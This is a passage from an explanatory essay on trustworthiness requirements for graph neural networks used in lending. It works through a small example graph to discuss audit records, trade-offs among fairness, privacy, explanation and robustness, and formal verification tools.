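| D bought a bicycle from F in three instalments, and a rule counted this as a regular link | Whoever built the graph |
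| F sent D small sums to create a link | F |
| D stopped paying F two years ago | The lender, which didn't update the graph |
| The payments are real but unrelated to whether D repays loans | The lender, which chose to use them |

The lender should answer to D in all five cases and settle the cost afterwards with whoever was at fault. D has no contract with the supplier and can't see the rules for building the graph. If each party could send D to the next, the complaint might never reach anyone who could act on it. This fits UNESCO's position that responsibility should always rest with somebody.

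A lender can't verify millions of edges in advance, but it can check the ones that matter when someone contests a decision, and D has only three. In a network with several layers, thousands of edges may affect one output, and the lender would depend on an explanation method to pick out the important ones. If that method is unstable or misleading, the lender may investigate the wrong edges and tell D that everything is in order.

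### The records an auditor needs

The right remedy for the clerk's mistake depends on which records the lender has kept. If it has just a list of edges, it can only delete D–F, which is not enough to get D the loan. If it can trace D–F to the original payments, it will find that the money went to A. Replacing D–F with A–D raises D's output to 0.55, and D gets the loan.

For each edge, an auditor would therefore need at least:

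- **Source.** The company that supplied the record, and a reference to the original payments.
- **Dates.** When the people made the payments, when the lender added the link and when it last checked it.
- **Meaning.** The rule that turned payments into a link, such as "at least three payments in six months".
- **Changes.** Who disputed, corrected or deleted the link, when and why.

For each decision, the lender should also keep the scores and edges it used, the model version and its hash, the output and the cut-off. If it gave D an explanation, it should record the method, the random seed, and whether the method deleted or silenced links. A dated log of changes lets an auditor rebuild the graph for any day, so the lender doesn't need to store a full copy daily.

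The lender can also use these records to identify whose decisions to reopen. The correction also lowers A's output to 0.675 and F's to 0.25, though neither decision changes. In a larger graph, the false link could have got F a loan. The lender would then have to either leave in place a decision it knows is wrong or withdraw the loan. Since F had no part in the mistake, it is fairer to let F keep the loan and have the lender or its supplier bear the risk.

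## Conflicts between the requirements

A lender that can meet each requirement separately may still be unable to meet them all at once. The EU expert group expected such conflicts in its 2019 guidelines. It recommends that an organisation identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the trade-off openly and judge it by the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. The organisation should document its reasons, and the decision-maker should be accountable for the choice and keep reviewing it. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the organisation should not proceed with the system in that form.

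NIST makes everyone involved responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. If a system's risks are unacceptable, its framework calls for development and deployment to stop until people can manage them. According to the framework, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. The framework also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a lender that leaks credit scores can't make up for it by being very fair.

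Neither text defines an acceptable trade-off. The lender should also check that a conflict is real before giving anything up, since a conflict that appears with one method may disappear with another.

Trustworthiness requirements are especially likely to conflict in graph models. Sensitive attributes, malicious edits and structural bias all spread through the same message-passing step (*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, 2026), so changing that step to meet one requirement tends to affect the others.

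### Fairness can expose links

Individual fairness brings the results of similar people closer together, and link-stealing attacks look for pairs of people with similar results. If "similar" means linked, the fairness method does part of the attacker's work. Zhang, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, studied this conflict. They measure similarity by shared neighbours, counting each person as their own neighbour, and argue as follows:

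1. Only people one or two steps apart share any neighbours, so the fairness method brings only those pairs closer.
2. Linked people are one step apart, so the average difference between their results falls.
3. In a large, sparse graph, nearly all unlinked pairs are more than two steps apart, so the average difference between unlinked people hardly changes.
4. The two averages move apart, and an attacker can distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones more easily.

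The third step is weaker than the paper's formula implies. For a bank with 10,000 customers and ten links each, the formula gives about one in a million unlinked pairs as two steps apart. But each of a customer's ten contacts has nine other contacts, so up to 90 people, or about 1% of customers, can be two steps from that customer. The conclusion still holds at 1%, but with 100 links each, most of the bank's customers could be two steps away, and the argument would fail.

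The experiments used a GCN with an added fairness penalty on three citation networks. The last column gives the relative change in the attack score. An attacker who only guesses scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Bias, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Change in attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.077 → 0.049 | 86.1% → 85.4% | +1.8% |
| Citeseer | 0.045 → 0.030 | 63.7% → 63.1% | +1.9% |
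| Pubmed | 0.071 → 0.011 | 85.4% → 83.4% | +3.5% |

The conflict here is small and not universal. Across three types of GNN, the attack score rose in seven of nine cases and fell slightly in the other two, both with GraphSAGE. On the Credit dataset, where links less often join people with the same label, the fairness penalty reduced bias by 13% and the attack score by 16%, but accuracy also fell.

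Protecting the links with differential privacy had much larger drawbacks. On Cora, a GCN with both the fairness penalty and noisy links lost over 40% of its accuracy. On Citeseer, the noise lowered the attack score by 16% but left the model 39% more biased than the original. Zhang, Yuan and Pan propose a less disruptive method. They train the network normally, then fine-tune it after reweighting the training examples and adding false links between nodes with different predicted labels. Bias and the attack score both fell in eight of nine cases, but with a GCN the attack score fell by less than 1%, and accuracy on Pubmed dropped to 81.6%.

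To compare methods, they multiply the change in bias by the change in the attack score and divide by the change in accuracy. On Cora, the GCN that lost over 40% of its accuracy scores 0.317 and their own method scores 0.015, so a lender that used only this formula would choose a nearly useless model. They avoid this by ranking accuracy above fairness and privacy, because a model's main purpose is to serve its users. The EU guidelines call for this kind of explicit choice, but D might rank the three differently.

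### When one change helps several requirements

Whether fairness and privacy conflict can depend on how "similar" is defined. Suppose the lender corrects its outputs with Kang and colleagues' method, described in the section on fairness, with α = 1. It can count two people as similar if they share a link, or instead if their credit scores differ by at most 0.2.

| | Graph model | Similar means linked | Similar means close in score |
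|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.654 | 0.622 |
| C | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.504 |
| E and F | 0.367 | 0.408 | 0.441 |
| Largest difference in a linked pair | 0.300 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Smallest difference in an unlinked pair | 0.308 | 0.200 | 0.074 |

When "similar" is defined as "linked", the correction leaves the decisions unchanged but makes the links easier to find. An attacker who ranks the pairs from most to least alike now sees a clear break after the seventh pair, where the difference jumps from 0.158 to 0.200. Before the correction, it rose only from 0.300 to 0.308. But the gap between the two averages, which is the measure used in the four-step argument, falls from 0.27 to 0.18 because all the outputs have moved closer together. A lender could therefore report better privacy while making the attack easier.

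When similar means close in score, the correction improves accuracy, fairness and the privacy of links. D gets the loan, and the lender approves exactly the four people who would repay. The attacker does worse because the unlinked pairs C–E and C–F now look more alike than the linked pairs A–C and B–C.

However, D's decision is now less robust. No single edge edit would have reversed D's refusal, but if someone now deletes the link between A and B, D's output drops to 0.482 and D loses the loan, although D has no link to either of them.

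### Explanations reveal other people

The most useful explanation for D was the counterfactual that the output would have been 0.50 instead of 0.375 without the links to E and F. D's own score is 0.6, so D can work out that C's score is 2 × 0.50 − 0.6 = 0.4. All four scores add up to 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for E and F together, an average of 0.25.

Leaving out the numbers partly helps. But if the lender tells D only that the loan would have been approved without E and F, D can still infer that their average score is below 0.5, and E and F had no say in what D was told.

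Explanations can reveal links even when they mention no other people. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (Olatunji, Funke and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations that list only which of a node's own features mattered. Its simplest attack compares these lists and guesses that nodes with similar lists are linked. The paper leaves out explanations that name nodes or edges, because those directly reveal part of the neighbourhood. D already knows whom D pays, but in a two-layer network an explanation for C could name the link between D and F.

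The table shows the results on Cora. Fidelity here is the share of predictions that stay the same when a tester keeps the listed features and replaces the others with random values.

| Explanation method | Attack score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, attacker compares the features | 0.80 | |
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Zorro | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Zorro-S | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| GraphLIME | 0.51 | 0.19 |
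| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Gradient explanations are the worst choice here, since they reveal the most about the links and little about how the model decides. With the two versions of Zorro, the lender has to trade off faithful explanations against private links. GNNExplainer seems to avoid this trade-off only because it rated nearly all 1,433 features as about equally important, so the attacker learned almost nothing from its lists, and D would have learned almost nothing from them either.

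The leak also depends on the data. On a network of Bitcoin traders with only eight features per account, the same attack scored at most 0.68. Withholding most of the explanations may not help much, since the attack still scored 0.88 on Cora with gradient explanations for only 30% of the nodes.

As a defence, Olatunji and colleagues randomly add features to each Zorro explanation and remove others. At the strictest setting, the attack score fell from 0.87 to 0.56, while fidelity fell from 0.89 to 0.84, which they describe as a slight loss. However, judging by their measure of how concentrated the explanations are, a typical list grew from about six features to about 370, which is too many for anyone to use to contest a decision.

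The privacy guarantee also looks overstated. The paper gives a total ε of 0.14 for this setting, at which each entry would be almost as likely to flip as to keep its true value, so only about half of the true features should have remained. About 75% remained, which fits a weaker scheme in which each entry keeps its true value 75% of the time. The total ε would then be nearly 1,600.

Adding noise to the features and labels isn't enough to hide a graph's links if the explanations stay public. *ReconXF* (2025) describes an attack that recovers links using only the public explanations and this noisy data.

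The lender could give the full calculation to an independent reviewer and tell D only which links counted. D could then dispute a false link, but would still learn something about E and F. The conflict disappears only if the lender stops using other people's scores to judge D, because an explanation would then reveal nothing about anyone else. If the lender can't find an acceptable balance between explanation and privacy, the EU rule against going ahead "in that form" suggests making this change.

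### Privacy can hide false reports

Local privacy makes false reports harder to recognise because people add noise to their data before the lender receives it. As an earlier section showed, two fake applicants with scores of zero could lower A's output from 0.70 to 0.42. If honest applicants add noise with a standard deviation of about 2, a reported score of zero, or even minus one, looks normal.

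He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-But-Verify*, propose a defence called VERITAS that relies on people's reports about each other:

1. Each person rates everyone else, with 0 for no relationship and 1 to 5 for increasing trust.
2. Each rating goes to the server unchanged with a certain probability. Otherwise, the person's device replaces it with a random different one.
3. The server compares the two ratings for each pair. It removes accounts that give much more trust than they receive, on the assumption that fake accounts claim close relationships with people who hardly know them.
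4. The server reduces the noise in the remaining data and trains the GNN.

Suppose a fake account gives everyone a 5 and gets a 1 from each honest neighbour. Without noise, the difference is 4. With a privacy budget of ε for each rating, the expected difference is

$$4 \times \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+5}$$

This is 3.8 for ε = 5, but only 0.9 for ε = 1 and 0.07 for ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy therefore directly weakens the evidence against fake accounts. (The paper prints a slightly different formula, which gives a negative difference for ε = 1.)

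That calculation covers only real relationships, but noise also creates false ones. At ε = 5, each person in a network of 10,000 would appear connected to about 640 strangers. The server's suspicion score includes these false relationships in its average, so a fake account with ten real ones would be much harder to spot than the formula implies.

In experiments where fake accounts equal to 1% of the nodes attacked four networks, VERITAS still raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.5 percentage points compared with no defence. On Cora, for example, GraphSAGE improved from 69.2% to 75.7%. Part of the gain comes from the noise reduction in the fourth step, but removing suspicious accounts contributed more.

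The attacker in the theoretical analysis always gives the highest rating. The paper assumes that attackers know the protocol, so they could give low ratings instead and avoid the imbalance that the server looks for. An honest newcomer would look suspicious if they trusted people who don't know them well yet. Better protection against fake accounts could therefore also make the system less fair to newcomers.

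Privacy and robustness don't always conflict. When a trusted lender holds the real data and adds the noise itself, it can inspect the records for fakes first. Differential privacy also limits the effect of any single record, including a false one. But this protection weakens quickly as the number of fake records grows. If one record can change the probability of a given result by at most a factor of 2, ten fake applicants could change it by a factor of about 1,000.

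### A benchmark of several requirements

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, published in May 2026, introduces GRL-Safety, a benchmark that compares 12 methods on 25 datasets, including citation networks, online shops and molecules. Two methods use only the links, three are ordinary GNNs, two first learn from unlabelled graphs, and five are foundation models or closely related models. The benchmark's five axes are corrupted data, shifts in the data, rare classes, fairness and explanation.

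| Test | How it works | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Feature noise | Add noise with twice each feature's normal spread | One ordinary GNN lost 1.3 points of accuracy, and the foundation model OFA lost 12.0 |
| Edge deletion | Delete half the edges at random | The same GNN lost 1.5 points, OFA 5.9, and the two links-only methods 9.6 and 9.8 |
| Shift in number of links | Train on well-connected nodes, test on poorly connected ones | GraphMAE had the smallest average loss, 6.75 points |
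| Shift over time | Train on papers up to 2010, test on papers from 2017 on | Even the most stable method, OFA, lost 9.6 points |
| Rare classes | Cut rare classes to a tenth of the largest class in training | On Cora, the links-only method DeepWalk recognised 7% of rare cases, and LLaGA recognised 54% |
| Fairness | Compare the best-connected fifth of nodes with the least-connected fifth | The foundation model GFT had a gap of 14.6 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another |
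| Explanation | Compare the edges marked as most important with random edges | GFT beat random edges by 31.3 points on a 100-point scale, and five of the eight methods tested by 14 or less |

No type of method did best on every test. GFT gave the most faithful explanations but had a large fairness gap on one dataset. OFA did best under the shift over time but badly with noisy features. On the fairness test, a different method had the smallest gap on each of the four datasets shown in the main results. The benchmark therefore reports each test separately and gives no overall score, which fits NIST's warning that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics.

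A model whose score drops less on unfamiliar data doesn't always perform better on that data. Another test compared models' scores on familiar molecules with their scores on molecules that had new structures. On one dataset, GraphSAGE had the smallest drop, from 66.7 to 56.9. OFA dropped further, from 84.0 to 66.6, but still scored much higher on the new molecules. Reporting only the drops would therefore make GraphSAGE look like the better choice.

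GRL-Safety leaves out privacy and attackers who adapt to the model, so it can't detect the conflicts between fairness and private links, explanation and privacy, or privacy and robustness. Random edge deletion is also weak evidence of how a model would handle an applicant like D, who would choose which two links to hide. Because the tests apply no fairness methods, they show that models have different strengths but not whether improving one requirement makes another worse.

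### One objective for robustness and fairness

Bahi describes a fairness intervention as a choice among trade-offs, not a free improvement. A method called DICT aims to do better than that. *Uncertainty-Constrained Trustworthiness for Graph Learning*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces it as a single way to train for both robustness and fairness. Instead of training only on the observed graph, the developer looks for the model with the smallest loss in the worst of many nearby cases:

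$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights and ℓ is its loss, a measure of error. The uncertainty set *U* contains every distribution of links, features and labels that the developer wants to guard against. There are infinitely many, so nobody can check them one by one. DICT relies on the loss changing only gradually when the data change. In the standard version of this argument, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary average loss plus *r* × *K*, where *r* is the size of the set and *K* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Training then penalises models that are too sensitive to small changes. DICT also expresses fairness as an uncertainty set, and it improved robustness and fairness in experiments on several datasets and types of GNN.

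This is possible in the lending graph. Suppose the lender gives 60% weight to each applicant's own score and 40% to the graph model's output. C and D then both get a combined score of 0.51, and the lender approves exactly the four people who would repay.

| Model | Errors | Errors in the worst case, one edge edit per applicant | Approval gap among people who would repay | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
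| Own scores | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Graph model | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 60/40 mixture | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0.67 |

The mixture matches or beats the graph model on every measure, so a lender that now uses the graph model could have avoided the conflict between robustness and fairness. The weights were chosen with advance knowledge of who would repay, but a method that searches for a better model could find such improvements in real data.

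Closing the parity gap, by contrast, conflicts with accuracy. Everyone in group 1 would repay, compared with one person in three in group 2, so any model that makes no errors has a parity gap of 0.67. To close the gap, the lender must refuse people who would repay or approve people who would default. DICT can't remove this conflict and can only help the lender find the smallest loss of accuracy for a given reduction in the gap. The size of the uncertainty set controls this trade-off. A larger set increases the penalty for sensitivity, and when the penalty is large enough, the best model gives everyone nearly the same output.

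The guarantee also depends on what the set contains. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026), which uses the same kind of objective to infer a graph's links from data, states that minimising the worst case controls the real risk if the set includes the true distribution. A lender might include small random errors in the payment records but not the possibility that past discrimination lowered every score in group 2 by 0.2. The lender could then truthfully report that its model performs well in the worst case, even though that discrimination still harms D.

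## Writing and verifying a specification for a graph model

A specification for the lending model starts with conditions that apply to every requirement: the applicants and edges on a stated date, the rule that turns payments into a link, and the cut-off of 0.5. It also helps to rewrite the model as a sum. An average is at least 0.5 exactly when its scores' distances above and below 0.5 add up to zero or more. The lender therefore approves applicant *v* if

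$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} (x_u - 0.5) \ge 0$$

where *x* is a credit score and *m* is the applicant's margin. D's margin is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5.

### One specification in five rows

Each row below starts from the EU guidelines. The thresholds, deadline and job titles are the lender's own, because the guidelines supply none.

| Guideline clause | Requirement | Formal statement | Evidence | Who answers for it | Not measured |
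|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Resilient and secure" | One false or hidden link never changes a decision | Every applicant gets the same decision in every graph with one link added or deleted | Proof, repeated when links change | Head of fraud | Fake accounts, false scores, the effort of faking a link |
| "Full respect for privacy and data protection" | A result reveals little about anyone else | Node-level differential privacy with ε at most 4, δ = 0.01 and at most three links per person | Proof, plus trial attacks | Data protection officer | Inferences from general patterns, and consent |
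| "Unfair bias must be avoided" | People who would repay have the same chance in both groups | Their approval rates differ by at most 0.05 | Statistical test | Head of lending | Whether refused people would have repaid |
| Explanation "as far as possible" | Refused applicants learn which links decided the result | The smallest set of links whose deletion brings the margin to 0 or more, or a statement that none exists | Exact search | Head of customer service | Whether applicants understand it |
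| Auditability and redress | The lender can repeat any decision and correct errors | Stored records reproduce every sampled output, and the lender reviews all decisions a correction affects within 30 days | Outside audit | A named director | People who never complain |

The lending model fails the requirements in the first three rows. One new link to A would get E a loan, the outputs contain no noise, and the lender refuses the only person in group 2 who would repay. Whether it meets the last two requirements depends on what the lender stores and whom it employs.

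To meet the requirement in the privacy row, the lender could add random noise to each margin before deciding. Deleting a link changes two margins by at most 0.5 each, while removing a person with three links changes three other people's margins. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, ε is about 3.7 for a link and 4.9 for a person. These values come from an exact calculation, which gives lower results than the general formula in the section on privacy.

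Every row contains a choice that the guidelines leave open, and another choice can reverse the verdict:

| Row | Choice in the specification | Verdict | Another choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Attackers can add or delete a link | Fails | They can only delete one | Passes |
| Privacy, with the noise above | Protect a person | Fails | Protect a link | Passes |
| Fairness | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | Fails | Linked people get similar results, with no more bias than own scores give | Passes |
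| Explanation for D | Delete links | Names E and F | Silence neighbours but still count them | Finds no links to name |
| Redress, if the lender reviews only D's case | Review every decision a correction affects | Fails | Review only the contested decision | Passes |

The rows also affect each other. With the noise, D has about a 16% chance of approval each time the model runs, so "the same decision" in the first row becomes ambiguous. The lender would have to compare approval probabilities and choose how much they may differ.

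More seriously, a model that refuses everybody passes all five rows. No edit changes its decisions, nobody can learn anything from its results, both groups have an approval rate of zero, and the explanation is always that no link would have helped. The specification needs a sixth row, for accuracy. If that row requires the lender to approve 90% of the people who would repay, the lending model fails because it approves only three out of four. If the row only requires the model to make no more errors than it would using people's own scores alone, the model passes, because both methods make one error in six.

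### Why a specification stays incomplete

The roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues gives a similar example, in which an automated car has to cross a market square full of people. Waiting until the way is completely clear is safest, but the car makes more progress by creeping forward. Following safety rules strictly can therefore make a system worse at its job, and some of the social norms that would resolve this conflict are unwritten.

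The roadmap lists ten challenges, several of which arise in the lending graph. Most conventional methods assume that engineers can specify all requirements before a system goes into operation, but the lender's graph changes with every payment, and the specification will change too. Abeywickrama and colleagues want tools that compare versions of a specification by meaning as well as text. If the lender changes "three payments in six months" to "three payments in twelve months", a text comparison shows one altered word, but the new rule could add thousands of links to a large graph.

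Different people also need different things from the same requirement. An explanation can help an applicant correct a mistake, or help a company show that it follows the rules. A regulator checking D's refusal needs all four scores, but D shouldn't see E's score. The requirement "The lender explains its decisions" is too vague for either purpose unless it specifies who receives the explanation and what it contains.

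Some requirements are hard to state formally because nobody can define the right answer. Developers may then specify only that a system should agree with experts, as with software that reads medical scans. A lender could require its model to agree with experienced loan officers. Agreement is easy to measure, but the model could achieve it by copying the officers' prejudices.

Missing assumptions also cause problems. In one of the roadmap's examples, a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller from this specification reports that none is possible, because the specification doesn't state that walls stand still. The lender would have a similar problem if it required that no change to the links ever reverse a decision. Without a limit on the changes, only a model that ignores links could pass. A limit makes the requirement achievable, but the guarantee then depends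 on the limit being realistic.

### What the lender can prove

The robustness row is easy to check for the lending model because each edit changes a margin by a fixed amount. A single edit to D's links adds between 0.1 and 0.4, less than the 0.5 D needs. A bank with a million customers could run the same check by sorting the possible edits and adding up the largest. Abeywickrama and colleagues want developers to design systems that are easy to check, which is a good reason to use a simple model if its predictions are nearly as accurate.

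The shortcut fails for a trained network with several layers, because the effect of one edit can depend on the others. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, note that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the number of editable links grows. The search is still finite, because a given graph has a finite number of edited copies.

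Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, asked about properties that cover every possible graph, such as "no applicant with a perfect score is ever refused". They call a class of properties formally verifiable if some algorithm always gives the correct yes or no answer. For networks that classify whole graphs, no such algorithm exists if the graphs can be of any size, with enough links per node and enough information in the features. The proof turns an unsolvable puzzle into a question about a network:

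1. In Post's correspondence problem, each type of tile has one word on top and another below. The question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and the bottom. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order first, third, first, second spells "aabbaaabb" on both lines. No algorithm can answer this question for every set of tiles.
2. A graph can represent a row of tiles. One chain of nodes spells the top text, a second chain spells the bottom text, and links between the chains mark where each tile begins.
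3. To check that the graph represents a valid solution, it is enough to compare each node with its neighbours, which message passing can do.
4. Sälzer and Lange construct a network that adds up the violations over all nodes. Its output is 0 only if the graph is a valid solution.
5. An algorithm that could always tell whether some graph gives the output 0 would therefore solve the puzzle, which is impossible.

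Unlimited size matters because nobody knows in advance how long a solution might be.

Networks that classify single nodes, like the lender's, can be verified if the number of links per node is limited. An algorithm can unfold the part of the graph within reach of the network's layers into a tree, copying any node that it reaches by more than one route. Because links are limited, there are finitely many tree shapes. For each shape, the network becomes an ordinary neural network with fixed connections, which existing algorithms can verify.

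Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks that sum over neighbours, but the argument also works for averages, because each shape fixes the number to divide by. With one layer and at most three links per person, the lender has four shapes to check, from no neighbours to three. An applicant with a perfect score and one neighbour always gets the loan, even if that neighbour scores zero. With two neighbours who score zero, the average is 0.33, so the property fails.

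The number of shapes grows very quickly with the number of links allowed per person. With two layers, there are 20 shapes if people have at most three links and about 9 × 10⁵⁸ if they have at most 100. The positive result no longer holds if the specification can require one node, such as a payment company that every customer uses, to be linked to all the others. That node could give the network access to the entire graph.

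The impossibility result assumes exact numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove that a verification algorithm exists for limited-precision networks, even ones that sum over the whole graph. However, any such algorithm's worst-case running time must grow faster than any fixed power of the input's size. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows that the problem falls into an easier class without the whole-graph sum, but no known method is fast in every case there either. Limiting the number of nodes makes the problem easier again, though it is still NP-complete.

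### How large a model the exact tools can handle

Exact verifiers avoid these difficulties by checking limited changes to one known graph. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) introduced SCIP-MPNN, a tool that expresses the question as an optimisation problem. GNNev, which Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska introduced in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), extended the approach to averages and to changes in features. Lu, Tan and Benedikt's RobLight instead searches through the edits directly, using quick checks to rule out many combinations at once.

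| Tool | Layers | Graphs tested | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN, nodes | 2 | Citation networks of 2,708 and 3,312 papers | Up to 10 deleted links |
| SCIP-MPNN, whole graphs | 3 | Molecules and proteins, averaging 18 and 33 nodes | Added and deleted links |
| GNNev | 3 | The same datasets, plus fraud data from Amazon and Yelp | Deleted links, links added from a chosen list, changed features |
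| RobLight, nodes | 4 | Networks of 183 to 3,312 nodes | Up to 10 deleted links |

RobLight solved all 10,832 cases for a four-layer averaging network on Cora, taking 0.11 seconds per case on average. GNNev solved 7,473 within the limit of 300 seconds per case. RobLight can also find exactly how many link deletions can be made without changing a prediction. For the same network, one deletion was enough to change the prediction for 535 of the 2,708 papers, while no number of deletions could change it for 1,422. Some of those 1,422 probably have no incoming links to delete.

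A four-layer network on a few thousand nodes is much smaller than a bank's full graph, although a verifier needs only the part of the graph that can affect the applicant. The bigger limitation is that GNNev, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is exact only with respect to the list of links that an attacker may edit. Large graphs have too many missing links to list them all, so the node tests mostly cover deletions. A lender that did the same would report that its model passes the robustness row, even though adding one link gets E a loan.

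A requirement that limits only changes to links doesn't cover changes to features, which can be just as easy to exploit. On the Amazon fraud data, GNNev found that changing only the length of a username, to a value between 1 and 10, reversed the prediction for 29.1% of the accounts it tested.

The software that produces a proof can also be wrong. The SCIP-MPNN experiments left out cases where two optimisation programs disagreed (376 of 7,880, going by the reported totals). Lu and colleagues warn that one version of the tool can report that no attack exists when one does. An auditor should want a proof that a second program can check. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation-based methods like theirs allow this but RobLight does not, so the fastest tool isn't necessarily the best for an audit.

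Other tools are not exact. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents GNNV, which keeps the links fixed and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. If the whole range is acceptable, the requirement is proved; otherwise, the result may be inconclusive. The researchers tested GNNV on electricity grids with 24 to 118 connection points, requiring predicted voltages to stay within a permitted range. On the largest grid, it verified 91.5% of the outputs when power inputs could vary by 0.1%, and 76.8% when they could vary by 1%. Unlike electrical engineers, who already have a permitted range to test against, the lender has to choose its own.

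These tools cover changes made after training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) provides guarantees against altered links and labels in the training data. Its method for labels works on a network of about 169,000 papers.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining different kinds of evidence, because complete assurance of a complex system may be unachievable. Each kind alone would miss some of the lender's problems.

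A proof covers every case within its limits, so it is the best evidence that a model can withstand someone looking for the one harmful edit. Random testing is weak evidence of this. If 300 independent tests find no failure, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But if one edit in 10,000 would get D a loan, there is a 97% chance that 300 random edits miss it, and D only has to find it once. Tests on linked applicants are also not independent, so 300 of them provide less evidence than 300 independent tests.

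The lender needs statistical evidence for the fairness row, because no proof about a model can show who would repay. Testing is also a useful check on the privacy proof, because the proof applies to a formula and the running program may not match it. This seems to have happened with the explanation scheme whose stated ε looked far too low.

Both kinds of evidence go out of date. Suppose D starts making regular payments to A. D's margin rises from −0.5 to −0.1, but the lender still refuses the loan, so monitoring only decisions would not reveal the change. Any one of the four remaining edits to D's links would now get D approved, so the old proof no longer holds. The lender should therefore repeat the proof whenever a relevant link changes, which takes almost no time for the lending model but could take a lot of computation for a four-layer network.

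Monitoring also needs a way to tell whether a decision was right, which Chance and colleagues describe as an unresolved problem. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. That would cost money and give some people loans they can't afford, but without it the lender can't measure the most important entry in the last column of the fairness row.

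### Whether a partial specification misleads people

A specification with gaps could be worse than none, partly because formal notation makes it look thorough even when it omits the easiest attack. A lender could advertise a model as "formally verified" because it passed the deletion-only test, and few customers would ask which changes the proof covered. Staff would also have a reason to work on the rows with numbers and neglect the last column.

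The reply is that people can find a gap in an explicit specification and argue about it. If the lender promises only that its system is "resilient and secure", D can hardly prove it wrong. If the lender promises that no single added or deleted link changes a decision, D can refute the promise with the link from A to E. If the lender promises this only for deletions, a regulator can ask why it left out additions.

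Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish between using an incomplete specification to learn about a system and using it to prove something. It is useful for learning, because people get feedback early and with little effort, but it can give the wrong answer in a proof. The reply therefore seems to me stronger than the objection while the lender uses the table to find faults, and weaker once the lender uses it to advertise.

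A lender that publishes the verdicts should have to publish the "not measured" column beside them and name someone responsible for each gap.
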